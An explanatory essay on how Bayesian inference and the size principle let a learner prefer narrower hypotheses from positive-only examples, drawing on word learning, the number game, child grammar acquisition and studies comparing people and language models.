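# Avoiding overgeneralisation from positive examples with Bayesian inference over nested hypotheses

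## Why positive examples cannot expose a hypothesis that is too broad

Learning from positive examples means working out what a category, rule or language includes by seeing only cases that belong to it. Children learn many of their first words this way. The learner can overgeneralise by settling on a category wider than the true one, and every later example will also fit the wider category. Bayesian inference, a method of revising degrees of belief as evidence comes in, can give the learner grounds for preferring a narrower category even though no example has contradicted the wider one.

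A learner who has never heard the word "fep" sees a speaker point to three Dalmatians in turn, saying "fep" each time. The word could mean Dalmatians, dogs or animals, and all three meanings fit every example. Xu and Tenenbaum, who give this case in *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference* (2007), point out that the later Dalmatians rule out no meaning that the first one left open, but that the narrow meaning still seems more likely after several Dalmatians than after one. A learner who only eliminated hypotheses that the evidence contradicts would have no reason to find the narrow meaning more likely as the examples accumulated.

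The extension of a hypothesis is the set of all cases that belong if the hypothesis is true. For "fep means dogs", it is the set of all dogs. Every Dalmatian is a dog and every dog is an animal, so the three candidate meanings are nested, which means their extensions lie one inside another. The three Dalmatians are positive-only data because they are examples of what belongs, with no examples of what does not.

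Suppose that "fep" means dogs and that the speaker never makes a mistake. A learner who has guessed "Dalmatians" will discover the error when the speaker points to a poodle and says "fep". The same poodle rules out "spotted animals", which leaves out poodles and includes leopards, so the learner drops the mistake about leopards too. But no dog can contradict the guess "animals", because every dog is an animal. The learner would need a negative example, such as someone pointing to a cat and saying that it is not a fep, and positive-only data contain no negative examples.

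In general, let T be the true extension and H the extension of the learner's hypothesis. A positive example contradicts the hypothesis only if it lies in T and outside H. If H contains all of T, no such example exists. This is the subset problem. Negative examples can contradict a hypothesis that is too broad, but not one that is only too narrow. If "feps" means "dogs" and the learner guesses "Dalmatians", no negative example can contradict the guess, because anything that is not a dog is also not a Dalmatian.

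The same problem arises in grammar, where the sets are less obvious. MacWhinney (2004), in *A multiple process solution to the logical problem of language acquisition*, gives the example of a child who hears regular past tenses, forms the rule "add -ed", and so produces "goed". The child also hears "went", but this does not contradict a grammar that allows both forms, so without further information the grammar will always be too broad.

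MacWhinney also gives a miniature version in which the sentences are strings of letters. The learner hears ABD, AC and ACD. The language may consist of exactly those three strings, or it may follow a rule in which each string starts with A, optionally adds C, and then either stops or ends with D or BD. This rule produces A, AC, AD, ABD, ACD and ACBD. The second hypothesis is more like a grammar, since it produces strings the learner has not heard, and it contains the first. If ACBD is not a sentence of the language, hearing more sentences of the language will not show the learner that it is excluded.

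### Correction and absence

Two kinds of evidence could help a learner reject a hypothesis that is too broad. Direct negative evidence is a signal from someone else that a particular case does not belong, such as a parent answering "goed" with "no, went". Indirect negative evidence is the absence of an expected kind of example, which the learner takes as a sign that such examples are not allowed. For example, a child may notice that adults constantly talk about where they went but never say "goed".

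The problem became prominent in the study of child language because children seemed to get so little correction. B. F. Skinner had proposed in 1957 that adults shape a child's speech by rewarding closer and closer approximations to their own, and Noam Chomsky replied two years later that he could find no support for the idea. In 1967 E. Mark Gold treated the question mathematically, comparing a learner who can ask an infallible informant about any sentence with one who only hears correct sentences. He proved that the second learner cannot learn some families of languages. The subset problem largely disappears if parents act as informants. Otherwise, something else must keep the child from adopting too broad a grammar, and many linguists concluded that it was inborn knowledge of what grammars can be like.

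Early evidence suggested that parents do not tell children which of their sentences are ungrammatical. Roger Brown and Camille Hanlon reported in 1970 that explicit verdicts such as "right" and "wrong" did not depend on whether the child's sentence was grammatical. A much-repeated anecdote from David McNeill, which MacWhinney retells, describes a child who keeps making an error despite being corrected. The child says "Nobody don't like me", and the mother supplies "Nobody likes me". After eight such exchanges, she asks the child to listen carefully and repeats the correct sentence, and the child replies, "Oh! Nobody don't likes me."

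Morgan, Bonamo and Travis (1995), in *Negative Evidence on Negative Evidence*, called this empirical basis "rather slim", but by then several groups had found a subtler signal. Adults often answer a child's faulty sentence with a recast, a repaired version of it, such as "See the ball" for "See ball". In the early stages of learning, ungrammatical sentences drew more recasts than grammatical ones. Children may not be able to use this difference, because adults recast grammatical sentences too. A child who says "He turned the light on" may well hear "Yes, he turned on the light", and would be wrong to take that as a correction.

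Morgan and colleagues looked at what happened after recasts. They examined transcripts of three children, covering more than 9,000 uses of singular nouns that need an article in English, as well as the children's questions with words such as "what" and "where". If recasts work as corrections, errors should fall after frequent recasting. Instead, recasts predicted lower grammaticality later on. This correlation does not show that recasts do harm, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that children treat them as corrections.

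Marcus (1993), in *Negative evidence in language acquisition*, calculated that parental feedback is so noisy that a child would have to repeat the same sentence word for word at least 85 times to decide with reasonable certainty that it is ungrammatical. He also suspected that part of the pattern in parents' replies is an artefact. Nearly everything parents say is grammatical, so any child's sentence they repeat exactly will usually be grammatical, whether or not they are giving feedback.

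Chouinard and Clark (2003), in *Adult reformulations of child errors as negative evidence*, reached the opposite conclusion. They followed five children between the ages of two and four, three learning English and two learning French. Adults reformulated the children's errors significantly more often than they repeated error-free utterances, and the children showed that they were paying attention, for instance by repeating the corrected element in their next turn. This is good evidence that children notice the corrections, but weaker evidence that they give up the incorrect forms. Morgan and colleagues had already raised this concern about earlier positive results, noting that a child may add the correct form to the grammar and keep the incorrect one. The child would then have both "went" and "goed", and the grammar would still be too large.

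Observation alone cannot easily show whether caregivers' feedback helps children learn grammar, since every child receives several kinds of feedback at once and nobody can ethically withhold one of them for years. Nikolaus and Fourtassi (2026), in *Modeling Children's Grammar Learning via Caregiver Feedback in Natural Conversations*, used small language models as stand-ins for children. They trained the models on speech addressed to children, then with rewards that imitated caregivers' requests for clarification. In an example of such a request from Fourtassi (2026), *Learning Grammar from Caregiver Feedback*, a child says "Need some milk", the caregiver says "Hm?", and the child tries again with "I need some milk". The extra training made the models' own utterances more grammatical but did not improve their scores on demanding tests of grammatical knowledge.

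Liu, Schweitzer and Fourtassi (2026), in *Which Forms of Caregiver Feedback Support Grammar Learning?*, compared four types of feedback and found a similar split. Reusing the child's sentence frame, as when a caregiver answers "I eat" with "Mommy eats too", was the most useful. Rewards based on this reuse raised the estimated probability that a generated utterance was grammatical by 7.7 percentage points in models first trained on a million words, and by 6.0 points in models trained on ten million. Rewards based on clarification requests raised it by 5.0 and 3.1 points, respectively. Rewards for replies that stayed on the child's topic lowered grammaticality, possibly because caregivers stay on topic precisely when they are repairing an error.

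None of the four reliably helped on tests where the model has to prefer a grammatical sentence to an almost identical ungrammatical one. An artificial reward that directly targeted grammatical errors did help on these tests, so the set-up could teach the distinction. For the subset problem, these tests matter more than the generated speech because they come closer to measuring whether the learner has stopped accepting the wrong form. Liu and colleagues warn against reading too much into the null result, since the tests overlap only partly with the errors children make. In 2026, Fourtassi still listed as an open question whether naturally occurring cues of this kind help children learn.

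Correction may help children more than the sceptics allowed, but none of these findings shows that children have an informant who rules on every sentence, and the learner shown three Dalmatians has had no correction at all. The remaining evidence is the absence of certain examples, which is hard to use. A child never hears most grammatical sentences, so not having heard a sentence doesn't by itself show that it is ungrammatical. Likewise, the absence of poodles from the first three feps is informative only if a poodle would probably have appeared by now had the word meant dogs. The learner therefore needs some expectation, under each hypothesis, of which examples would appear.

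The subset principle, an older answer, does not rely on such expectations. It is a fixed rule that the learner must never adopt a hypothesis when a narrower one also fits the data. This prevents overgeneralising but has drawbacks. The Bayesian answer keeps all the hypotheses and scores each one.

### Bayes' rule with two hypotheses

A hypothetical traveller has visited twelve villages, each with its own language. In each village, somebody taught the traveller one word by pointing to a dog. The word turned out to mean "Dalmatian" in three villages and "dog" in the other nine. The animal was a Dalmatian in all three "Dalmatian" villages and in three of the "dog" villages, and it was some other breed in the remaining six. The traveller reaches a thirteenth village, expects it to be like the others, and meets a speaker who is about to teach the word "fep" in the same way.

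Three villages in twelve had a word for Dalmatians, so before the speaker points at anything, the traveller gives the meaning "Dalmatians" a probability of 1/4 and "dogs" a probability of 3/4. The probability of a hypothesis before any examples is its prior.

The speaker points to a Dalmatian. Judging by the earlier villages, the probability of this is 3/3, or 1, if "fep" means "Dalmatian", and 3/9, or 1/3, if it means "dog". The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability of the observed examples if that hypothesis is true. The 1/3 is therefore the probability of being shown a Dalmatian if "fep" means "dog", not the probability that "fep" means "dog".

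The traveller wants the posterior, which is the probability of each hypothesis given the example, and can find it by counting the villages that match the example. In six of the twelve villages, the speaker also pointed to a Dalmatian. The word meant "Dalmatian" in three of those six and "dog" in the other three, so each hypothesis now has a probability of 1/2.

Bayes' rule reaches the same result without the villages. Multiply each hypothesis's prior by its likelihood, then divide by the total of these products over all the hypotheses, so that the posteriors add up to 1. With h for a hypothesis and X for the examples:

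P(h | X) = P(X | h) × P(h) ÷ [sum of P(X | h′) × P(h′) over every hypothesis h′]

| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "fep" means Dalmatians | 1/4 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| "fep" means dogs | 3/4 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

The example contradicted neither hypothesis, yet the probability of "Dalmatians" has doubled. Contradiction is the special case in which the likelihood is zero. If the traveller had also considered "fep means cats", the first Dalmatian would have multiplied that hypothesis's prior by zero and eliminated it. As long as the speaker makes no mistakes, examples never eliminate a hypothesis that is too broad, which is the subset problem. But its probability can still fall if another hypothesis gives the examples a higher likelihood.

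The broader hypothesis loses probability only if the likelihoods differ. Suppose that the speakers in all nine "dog" villages had also pointed to a Dalmatian, perhaps because no other breed lives in the region. Both likelihoods would then be 1, and the posteriors would equal the priors, 1/4 and 3/4. The traveller could calculate the likelihoods from a record of earlier villages, but a child hearing "fep" for the first time has no such record and must work them out from the hypotheses themselves and some idea of how the speaker picks examples.

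## Scoring nested hypotheses and finding when the smaller one wins

A learner with no record of earlier villages can still calculate likelihoods by assuming how the examples are chosen. The simplest assumption is that the speaker picks each example at random from the true extension, giving every member the same chance and ignoring earlier picks. Real speakers may pick differently, which changes the score, but random picking shows most clearly how a broad hypothesis can lose probability even when no example contradicts it.

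The psychologist Joshua Tenenbaum devised the number game to study how people learn concepts. A computer program follows a hidden rule that picks out some of the whole numbers from 1 to 100. It prints a few numbers that obey the rule, and the player judges which other numbers obey it too. Suppose the first number is 60 and the player is considering two rules, "multiples of 10" and "even numbers". Every multiple of 10 is even, so the hypotheses are nested. "Multiples of 10" has 10 members and "even numbers" has 50.

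### From one example to many

If the rule is "multiples of 10", the program chooses among 10 numbers, so the probability that it prints 60 is 1/10. If the rule is "even numbers", it chooses among 50, and the probability is 1/50. The number 60 fits both rules, but its likelihood is five times higher under the smaller one.

The difference arises because the probabilities a hypothesis gives to all possible examples must add up to 1. Tenenbaum's *Bayesian modeling of human concept learning* describes this as one unit of likelihood that each hypothesis must distribute over the examples it covers. "Even numbers" gives 60 a lower probability than "multiples of 10" does, because it must put four fifths of its unit on numbers that aren't multiples of 10, such as 34 and 72.

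Suppose that the program goes on to print 80, 10 and 30. The picks are independent, so their probabilities multiply. The likelihood of all four numbers is (1/10)^4, or 1 in 10,000, under "multiples of 10", and (1/50)^4, or 1 in 6,250,000, under "even numbers". In general, if a hypothesis h has k members, the likelihood of n examples is:

P(X | h) = (1/k)^n if h includes every example, and 0 otherwise

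The same examples have a higher likelihood under a smaller hypothesis, and the advantage grows exponentially with the number of examples. Xu and Tenenbaum call this the size principle.

To compare two nested hypotheses, let S be the smaller, with s members, and L the larger, with l members. Bayes' rule has the same denominator for both, so dividing one posterior by the other cancels it:

P(S | X) ÷ P(L | X) = [P(S) ÷ P(L)] × (l/s)^n

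The left-hand side is the posterior odds of S against L, and the expression in square brackets is the prior odds. Each example that fits both hypotheses multiplies the odds by l/s, which is 5 for the two number rules.

The formula matches a common intuition. If the rule is really "even numbers", only one pick in five should be a multiple of 10, and the chance of four in a row is 1 in 625. Xu and Tenenbaum call this kind of run a suspicious coincidence. There is no coincidence to explain if the rule is "multiples of 10", because the program could only have printed multiples of 10. *Bayesian concept learning* (Murphy, 2007) gives a more extreme case with the numbers 16, 8, 2 and 64. All four are even, but they are also powers of two, and there are only six of those from 2 to 64. The likelihood ratio is (50/6)^4, or almost 5,000 to 1, in favour of powers of two.

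The formula depends on how many examples appear, not on which multiples of 10 they are. If the program printed 10 four times, the odds would shift as much as if it had printed four different multiples of 10. This is correct if the program picks independently from the whole set each time. But a speaker who points four times at the same Dalmatian may have made only one pick, and a learner who counts four will narrow the word's meaning too quickly. If the program never repeats a number, the smaller hypothesis gains slightly faster. After three different multiples of 10, the likelihood ratio is (50 × 49 × 48) ÷ (10 × 9 × 8), or about 163, instead of 125.

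### Overcoming a prior that favours the larger hypothesis

The size principle affects only the likelihood, so a learner may have good reason to go on believing the larger hypothesis for a while. Suppose that the player has seen many rounds of the game, and that "even numbers" was the rule 99 times as often as "multiples of 10". The prior odds are then 1 to 99 against the smaller rule. If every number that the program prints is a multiple of 10, the probabilities change as follows:

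| Examples seen | Likelihood ratio | Odds of "multiples of 10" to "even numbers" | Posterior of "multiples of 10" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 to 99 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 to 99 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 25 | 25 to 99 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 125 | 125 to 99 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 625 | 625 to 99 | 0.86 |

Learners usually have more than two candidates. They can score each one in the same way, multiplying its prior by (1/k)^n and dividing by the total. An online textbook chapter, *The Number Game & the Size Principle*, does this for seven rules about the numbers from 1 to 30, all with equal priors. After the single example 10, four rules remain:

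| Rule | Members | Posterior after 10 | Posterior after 10, 20 and 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiples of 10 | 3 | 0.625 | 0.991 |
| Numbers from 1 to 10 | 10 | 0.188 | 0 |
| Even numbers | 15 | 0.125 | 0.008 |
| All numbers | 30 | 0.062 | 0.001 |

The probability of "numbers from 1 to 10" drops to zero because 20 contradicts it. No number can contradict "all numbers", so its probability never reaches zero, but three examples make it about a thousand times less probable than "multiples of 10".

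### How many examples the smaller hypothesis needs

Let B be the prior odds in favour of the larger hypothesis, so that B is 99 in the example. The smaller hypothesis becomes the more probable one when (l/s)^n is greater than B. Taking logarithms of both sides gives the threshold:

n > ln(B) ÷ ln(l/s)

For the number rules, this is ln(99) ÷ ln(5), or about 2.86, so the smaller rule becomes more probable at the third example, as in the table. A learner who wants a larger margin can require posterior odds of R to 1, which replaces B with R × B. For odds of at least 20 to 1, the threshold is ln(20 × 99) ÷ ln(5), or about 4.7, so the learner needs five examples.

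Because B appears inside a logarithm, the smaller hypothesis needs only a few more examples to overcome even a very unfavourable prior. If the prior odds were a million to one in favour of "even numbers", nine multiples of 10 would be enough to reverse them.

The ratio of the sizes can make a much greater difference. Suppose one rule has 100 members and the other has the same 100 plus one more. With even prior odds, the smaller rule moves ahead after one example, but only slightly, because each example multiplies the odds in its favour by 1.01. Reaching 20 to 1 takes ln(20) ÷ ln(1.01), which rounds up to 302 examples. Rules with one and two members also differ by a single member, but their size ratio is 2, so each example doubles the odds and five examples are enough.

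Slow cases are common because many categories have near-copies that leave out a member or two. Murphy points out that after 16, 8, 2 and 64, the rule "powers of two except 32" has a higher likelihood than "powers of two". The rule without 32 has five members instead of six, so the likelihood ratio after four examples is (6/5)^4, or about 2. Few people would take the exception seriously, and the learner needs a prior that reflects this. If the prior odds are 1,000 to 1 in favour of plain "powers of two", the version without 32 becomes more probable only after 38 examples, none of them 32.

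### The chance of narrowing wrongly

The same calculation shows how often the size principle misleads. If the larger hypothesis is true, a learner will favour the smaller one by mistake only if every example so far happens to lie inside it, which has probability (s/l)^n. With prior odds of 1 to 99, the player needs three multiples of 10 before favouring the smaller rule, and so will be misled in (1/5)^3, or 0.8%, of the rounds in which the rule is "even numbers".

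This probability is the reciprocal of the likelihood ratio. To reach posterior odds of R to 1, the learner needs a likelihood ratio of at least R × B, so the chance of getting there by accident is at most 1 ÷ (R × B). This limit covers the whole course of learning, because a player can wrongly favour "multiples of 10" at the tenth number only if the first three were also multiples of 10. For the missing 32, the chance of drawing 38 powers of two without a 32 is (5/6)^38, or about 1 in 1,000.

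A single example can correct a learner who has wrongly narrowed to the smaller rule. If the fifth number is 34, and the program never prints a number by mistake, the likelihood of "multiples of 10" becomes zero. Its posterior falls from 0.86 to zero, and "even numbers" gets all the probability. The same would happen after any number of multiples of 10. Such an example should come soon, because four in five even numbers aren't multiples of 10.

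The learner recovers more slowly when the smaller rule has 100 members and the larger has 101. If the larger rule is true, the chance of seeing 302 examples without the extra member is about 5%, and it then takes another 101 examples on average for that member to appear. Until then, the learner is wrong about only one case in 101. When examples are drawn at random with equal chances, errors that take a long time to correct affect only a small part of the category, though they may still be serious if that part matters more than the rest.

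### When some cases are more common than others

Equal chances are plausible for a computer program but not for dogs or sentences. Some breeds are far more common than others, and a speaker can only point to the dogs that are around. A language may also have infinitely many sentences, in which case counting the members of two nested grammars does not give a ratio.

The likelihood depends on how much probability a hypothesis puts on each case, so the number of cases is not what matters. Suppose that the broad hypothesis gives a total probability of e to the cases that the narrow one excludes. "Dogs", for example, might give a probability of 0.98 to breeds other than Dalmatians. The narrow hypothesis has to put the whole of its probability on the remaining cases. If it keeps them in the same proportions to one another, each of their probabilities rises by a factor of 1 ÷ (1 − e). Every example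 that fits both hypotheses therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the narrow one by:

1 ÷ (1 − e)

When all members of the larger extension are equally likely to be drawn, e is the fraction of that extension that lies outside the smaller one, and the factor is again l/s. In the traveller's "dog" villages, e was 2/3, so one Dalmatian multiplied the odds by 3.

How strongly each example favours "Dalmatian" over "dog" depends on the share of Dalmatians among the dogs the speaker meets, not on the number of breeds in the world. If that share is 2%, the first Dalmatian multiplies the odds by 50. If it is 90%, each example multiplies the odds by only 1.11, and the learner needs 29 examples to reach 20 to 1 from even priors.

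| Share e on the excluded cases | Factor per example | Examples needed for 20 to 1 from even priors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 5 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 29 |
| 0.01 | 1.01 | 299 |
| 0.001 | 1.001 | 2,995 |

When e is small, the learner needs roughly 3 ÷ e examples. If the excluded share is one in a thousand, that means about 3,000 examples, even if the learner starts with no preference for the broad hypothesis. Absence is informative only if the missing case would probably have appeared by now. If e is 0.001 and the broad hypothesis is true, there is a 99.7% chance that three examples contain none of the disputed cases, so the learner can infer almost nothing from their absence. This is also why rare verbs are a hard case for learning grammar.

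In *Learning from Positive Data*, Muggleton derives a more general form of the same score. The generality of a hypothesis, g(H), is the probability that a case from some background distribution belongs to it. If the teacher draws examples from that distribution but keeps only those that belong to the true concept, the posterior of H after n examples is proportional to P(H) × (1 ÷ g(H))^n. Generality replaces size, and the formula works for infinite extensions as well as finite ones.

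The choice of background distribution can greatly change the result. When Muggleton generated random sentences to test a learning program, only about 4 in 10,000 belonged to the target grammar. With that distribution, each grammatical example would multiply the odds of the target grammar over the hypothesis that every string of words is allowed by about 2,500. Muggleton adjusted the distribution so that half of the probability fell on grammatical sentences, which reduces the factor to 2.

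The simple factor also holds only if the two hypotheses give the same relative probabilities to the examples they share. Suppose a program following "even numbers" prints 10 half the time and the other 49 even numbers equally often the rest of the time, while a program following "multiples of 10" prints each multiple equally often. A single 10 then divides the odds of the smaller rule by 5, because its probability is 1/10 under that rule and 1/2 under the larger one. A single 20 multiplies the odds by 9.8. The learner therefore has to use the ratio of the two probabilities for each example. If the smaller rule is true, it still gains in the long run, at least as fast as the simple factor implies, because the logarithm of its odds rises by an average of at least ln(1 ÷ (1 − e)) per example.

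The threshold can also be expressed in terms of data compression. Hsu and Chater (2010), in *The Logical Problem of Language Acquisition*, measure how many extra bits it takes to write down a narrower grammar and how many bits that grammar saves each time it encodes a relevant sentence. The learner should adopt the narrower grammar once the total bits saved exceed the extra bits needed to write it down. Each bit represents a doubling of the odds, so the extra bits correspond to the prior odds against the narrower grammar, and the bits saved per sentence correspond to the evidence from one example.

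Their example is the verb "donate". English speakers say "I gave the museum some money" but not "I donated the museum some money". Under a grammar that treats the two verbs alike, "donate" would appear in the excluded pattern 80% of the time, so e is 0.8. Each use of the permitted pattern, as in "I donated some money to the museum", saves 2.3 bits, so it multiplies the odds by 5. Hsu and Chater examined 19 English constructions. Their estimates of the number of examples needed range from 7 to more than 10,000, depending on the construction, the collection of texts and the assumed size of the learner's existing grammar.

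### How closely people follow the size principle

The mathematics gives the conclusions a learner should draw under these assumptions, but people may draw different ones. Several groups have compared the two using a large public dataset of answers from the number game, in which people saw one to four numbers and judged whether other numbers fitted.

In *On Language Models' Sensitivity to Suspicious Coincidences*, Padmanabhan, Misra and colleagues (2025) checked which possible rule best matched people's answers. The more numbers people saw, the more strongly their answers favoured the smallest rule that fitted those numbers, although the trend was weaker than in a Bayesian model with the size principle. In *Evidence for the size principle in semantic and perceptual domains*, Peterson and Griffiths (2017) developed a more direct test of the principle and found support for it across varied datasets.

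Bazigaran and Sohn (2025), in *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, found that a Bayesian model of the number game matched people's answers slightly better without the size principle, when every rule that fitted the examples had a likelihood of 1. On a scale where 0 is a perfect match, the model scored 0.33 without the size principle and 0.36 with it. These averages include many cases in which people had seen only one number, where the size principle had little chance to matter, and adjusting the prior improved the full model's score to 0.30. Still, a Bayesian model can evidently fit people's answers fairly well without the size principle, so a good overall fit is weak evidence that people use it.

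Part of the mismatch may come from assuming that every member of a category is equally likely to be given as an example. Lake, Jagadish and Jiang (2026), in *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models*, tested several models on held-out sets of numbers. The standard Bayesian model's predictions correlated at 0.66 with people's answers. Fitting the prior of every rule to human data raised this only to 0.67, but also letting each rule give its members unequal probabilities raised it to 0.78. That last version had more than half a million parameters and could fit many other patterns in people's answers, but the improvement is what we would expect if people think some members of a category are likelier examples than others.

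People also overlook some small hypotheses. After the examples 66 and 78, the standard model gave "multiples of 6" a probability of 0.53, but people largely missed this rule or found it unconvincing. Lake and colleagues found that "even numbers" and rules about the last digit influenced people's answers much more than the standard model predicted.

Padmanabhan and colleagues found a more extreme version of this in language models. None of the five models they tested showed strong evidence of the effect when simply asked whether a program would print another number. One of them, GPT-4o, could identify even numbers, squares and powers of two almost perfectly, but did not use this knowledge. When the prompt listed such properties for each number, GPT-4o's preference for the smallest rule closely matched people's. These models are now old, so the result is a poor guide to current systems, but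 it illustrates that the size principle can favour a small hypothesis only if the learner is considering it.

### A checklist for the smaller hypothesis

A learner can expect the smaller of two nested hypotheses to win if all of these conditions hold:

- **It is on the list.** The learner is considering the smaller hypothesis and has given it a prior above zero.
- **It fits every example.** If the examples contain no mistakes, a single case outside the smaller hypothesis eliminates it.
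- **The examples come from the true extension.** If someone picked the cases without regard to the category and then labelled them, size gives no advantage.
- **The examples are separate picks.** Repeated sightings of the same case may count only once.
- **The larger hypothesis predicts something else often enough.** The share e must be large enough for the excluded cases to have had a real chance of appearing.
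- **There are enough examples.** From prior odds of B to 1 against it, the smaller hypothesis needs more than ln(B) ÷ ln(1 ÷ (1 − e)) examples to move ahead, or ln(R × B) ÷ ln(1 ÷ (1 − e)) to reach odds of R to 1.
- **No still smaller hypothesis does better.** "Powers of two except 32" will beat "powers of two" on likelihood until 32 appears, so the prior has to hold it back.

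## Drawing up the hypotheses and setting the prior

A learner can use the size principle to compare only the hypotheses it has listed. A learner who lists every possible category and gives them all the same prior never generalises, although this might seem the fairest way to start. In the number game, that list would contain every set of whole numbers from 1 to 100, which is more than 10^30 sets.

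Suppose the program prints 60, 80, 10 and 30. The candidate set containing only those four numbers has a likelihood of (1/4)^4, or 1 in 256, which is 39 times the likelihood of "multiples of 10". No smaller set fits the examples, so with equal priors the set of numbers seen so far is always the most probable. If the program then prints 20, the learner switches to the set of those five numbers. Xu and Tenenbaum conclude from this argument that a learner must give most logically possible hypotheses a prior of zero or close to it.

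Using all the sets instead of choosing one doesn't help. The posterior probabilities of the sets that contain 20 add up to about 0.48, but the total is the same for 37 and every other number the program has not printed, because nothing in the prior or the likelihood distinguishes one unseen number from another.

A much shorter list can cause the same problem if it includes very small sets. The number-game model of Bazigaran and Sohn includes mathematical rules and every interval between 1 and 100, even those containing a single number. After the example 43, the interval containing only 43 has the highest likelihood. A version of the model that ignored the prior and chose the hypothesis with the highest likelihood was the best match for o1-mini, an OpenAI model from 2024 that rarely accepted any other number after seeing a single example. This version was the worst match for people, who readily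 generalised from one number.

### A tree of categories from similarity ratings

To draw up the hypotheses for words such as "fep", Xu and Tenenbaum asked 22 adults to rate the similarity of pairs of photographs of animals, vegetables and vehicles. A clustering program grouped the most similar objects first, then merged the groups into larger ones, producing a tree in which Dalmatians sit inside dogs and dogs inside animals. Each cluster became a candidate meaning, except two that separated nearly identical objects. Every other set of objects, such as "dogs and green peppers", got a prior of zero.

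The tree also supplied the numbers. The height of a cluster measures how dissimilar its members are on average, and Xu and Tenenbaum used it as a stand-in for size, since nobody knows how many dogs a learner imagines. They set the prior from the gap between a cluster's height and that of the next cluster up:

P(h) ∝ height of the parent cluster − height of h

The gap is large when a cluster's members resemble each other much more than they resemble anything outside it, so distinctive clusters get a high prior. "Dogs" scored 0.131, while a slightly smaller cluster inside it, roughly "dogs with a lot of white on them", scored 0.023. The smaller cluster has the higher likelihood whenever all the examples fall inside it, but the prior odds are 5.7 to 1 against it. If it were 10% smaller than "dogs", it would take 17 such examples to give it the higher posterior probability.

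With this prior, the model's predictions correlated at 0.89 with adults' choices of further feps. Adults also seemed to expect a new word to name a category at the everyday level of "dog", "truck" or "pepper". Multiplying the priors of those three hypotheses by ten raised the correlation to 0.99. For three- and four-year-olds, the same change lowered the correlation from 0.91 to 0.89, so adults may have acquired this expectation by learning many words.

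The figure of 0.99 should be discounted somewhat, because Xu and Tenenbaum chose the factor of ten to fit the adults' answers and took the similarity ratings from the same adults. These adults had just done the word task and been told to rate the objects by whatever had mattered to them in it. The tree describes their categories well, but a tree drawn up in advance would probably fit less well.

### Expected sizes

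Some hypotheses differ mainly in extent. For example, a learner who wants to know which temperatures a medicine keeps at, and who sees only batches that have kept, must choose among ranges of different widths. An expected-size prior uses a rough idea of how wide such ranges tend to be. If the expected width is σ, a range of width s gets a prior proportional to e^(−s/σ). If σ is 10 degrees, a 5-degree range starts with odds of about 4.5 to 1 over a 20-degree range.

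Like the size principle, this prior favours narrow ranges, so it protects against ranges that are too wide but makes the learner narrow even faster. If very narrow ranges are implausible, the learner can multiply the prior by s. The extra s cancels the 1/s in the likelihood of the first example, so the size principle takes effect only from the second example.

A learner may also expect some kinds of category more than others. Bazigaran and Sohn's model divides its prior between rules and intervals. They first gave half to each, but the model came closest to people's answers when rules received 90%.

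### Short descriptions and broad hypotheses

A simplicity prior gives less probability to hypotheses with longer descriptions. In *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code*, Piriyakulkij, Acquaviva and colleagues (2026) make the prior for number categories proportional to e^(−w), where w is the number of words in the description. Each extra word therefore divides the prior by about 2.7.

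Narrowing a category usually takes extra words, so the shorter description often belongs to the broader hypothesis. The prior and the likelihood then pull in opposite directions. "Even numbers" has two words and 50 members. "Even numbers greater than 50" has five words and 25 members. The three extra words put the prior odds at e^3, or about 20 to 1, in favour of the broad rule, and each even number above 50 doubles the odds of the narrow one. If the program prints 58, 92, 64, 76 and 70, the narrow rule moves ahead at the fifth number:

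| Examples seen, all above 50 | Likelihood ratio | Posterior of "even numbers greater than 50" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 32 | 0.61 |
| 8 | 256 | 0.93 |

How much each word lowers a hypothesis's prior matters as much as the number of words. "Powers of two except 32" is two words longer than "powers of two", so if each word divides the prior by 2.7, the prior odds against it are only 7.4 to 1. It would become more probable than "powers of two" after 11 examples without a 32, and if 32 does belong, there is a 13% chance of such a run. For the prior odds to reach the 1,000 to 1 used earlier for this exception, each word would have to divide the prior by about 32.

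The length of a rule's description also depends on the language used, so a simplicity prior can be biased by the vocabulary available. If English had a single word for even numbers greater than 50, the prior would favour the narrow rule from the start.

### Four kinds of grammar on speech to one child

In *The learnability of abstract syntactic principles*, Perfors, Tenenbaum and Regier (2011) applied a simplicity prior to a real body of positive examples to find out whether a learner could discover that sentences consist of phrases nested inside other phrases. Chomsky had argued that children must know this innately, because they correctly form questions such as "Is the boy who is smiling happy?" although they hardly ever hear any. By one estimate, such questions make up fewer than one in a thousand of the sentences children hear.

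The examples were sentences that adults had said to a boy called Adam. The researchers replaced each word with its part of speech and removed ungrammatical sentences and some complicated types. This left 21,671 utterances with 2,336 distinct patterns, such as "pronoun, auxiliary, participle". They then compared four kinds of grammar:

- **A memorised list** contains every pattern in the data and allows nothing else.
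- **A one-state grammar** allows any part of speech to follow any other.
- **A regular grammar** builds a sentence from one end to the other. It often has to repeat the rules for a phrase wherever that phrase can occur.
- **A context-free grammar** defines a phrase once and can reuse it anywhere, including inside another phrase.

Among the grammars, the memorised list corresponds to the set containing only 60, 80, 10 and 30. It has the highest likelihood of any grammar, so only the prior can keep it from having the highest posterior probability. The one-state grammar is the opposite extreme, since almost nothing it allows is English.

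All four kinds of grammar began with equal probability. Within each kind, grammars that took more choices to write down had lower priors. To see the effect of more data, Perfors and colleagues started with only the most common patterns and added rarer ones in stages. The table gives the natural logarithm of prior times likelihood for the best hand-written grammar of each kind, so the score closest to zero is the best.

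| Distinct patterns | Memorised list | One-state | Regular | Context-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | **−116** | −130 | −138 | −182 |
| 37 | −764 | **−476** | −573 | −551 |
| 67 | −1,480 | **−764** | −875 | −856 |
| 268 | −7,337 | −3,338 | −2,892 | **−2,730** |
| 465 | −13,466 | −6,034 | −4,772 | **−4,649** |
| 2,336 | −85,730 | −40,365 | −27,779 | **−27,678** |

With eight patterns, averaging 1.6 words each, memorising them scores best. As patterns are added, the one-state grammar moves ahead because it is so simple, although it fits badly. From 268 patterns onwards, the context-free grammar scores best. On the full data, it leads the best regular grammar by 101 natural-log units, or odds of more than 10^43 to 1.

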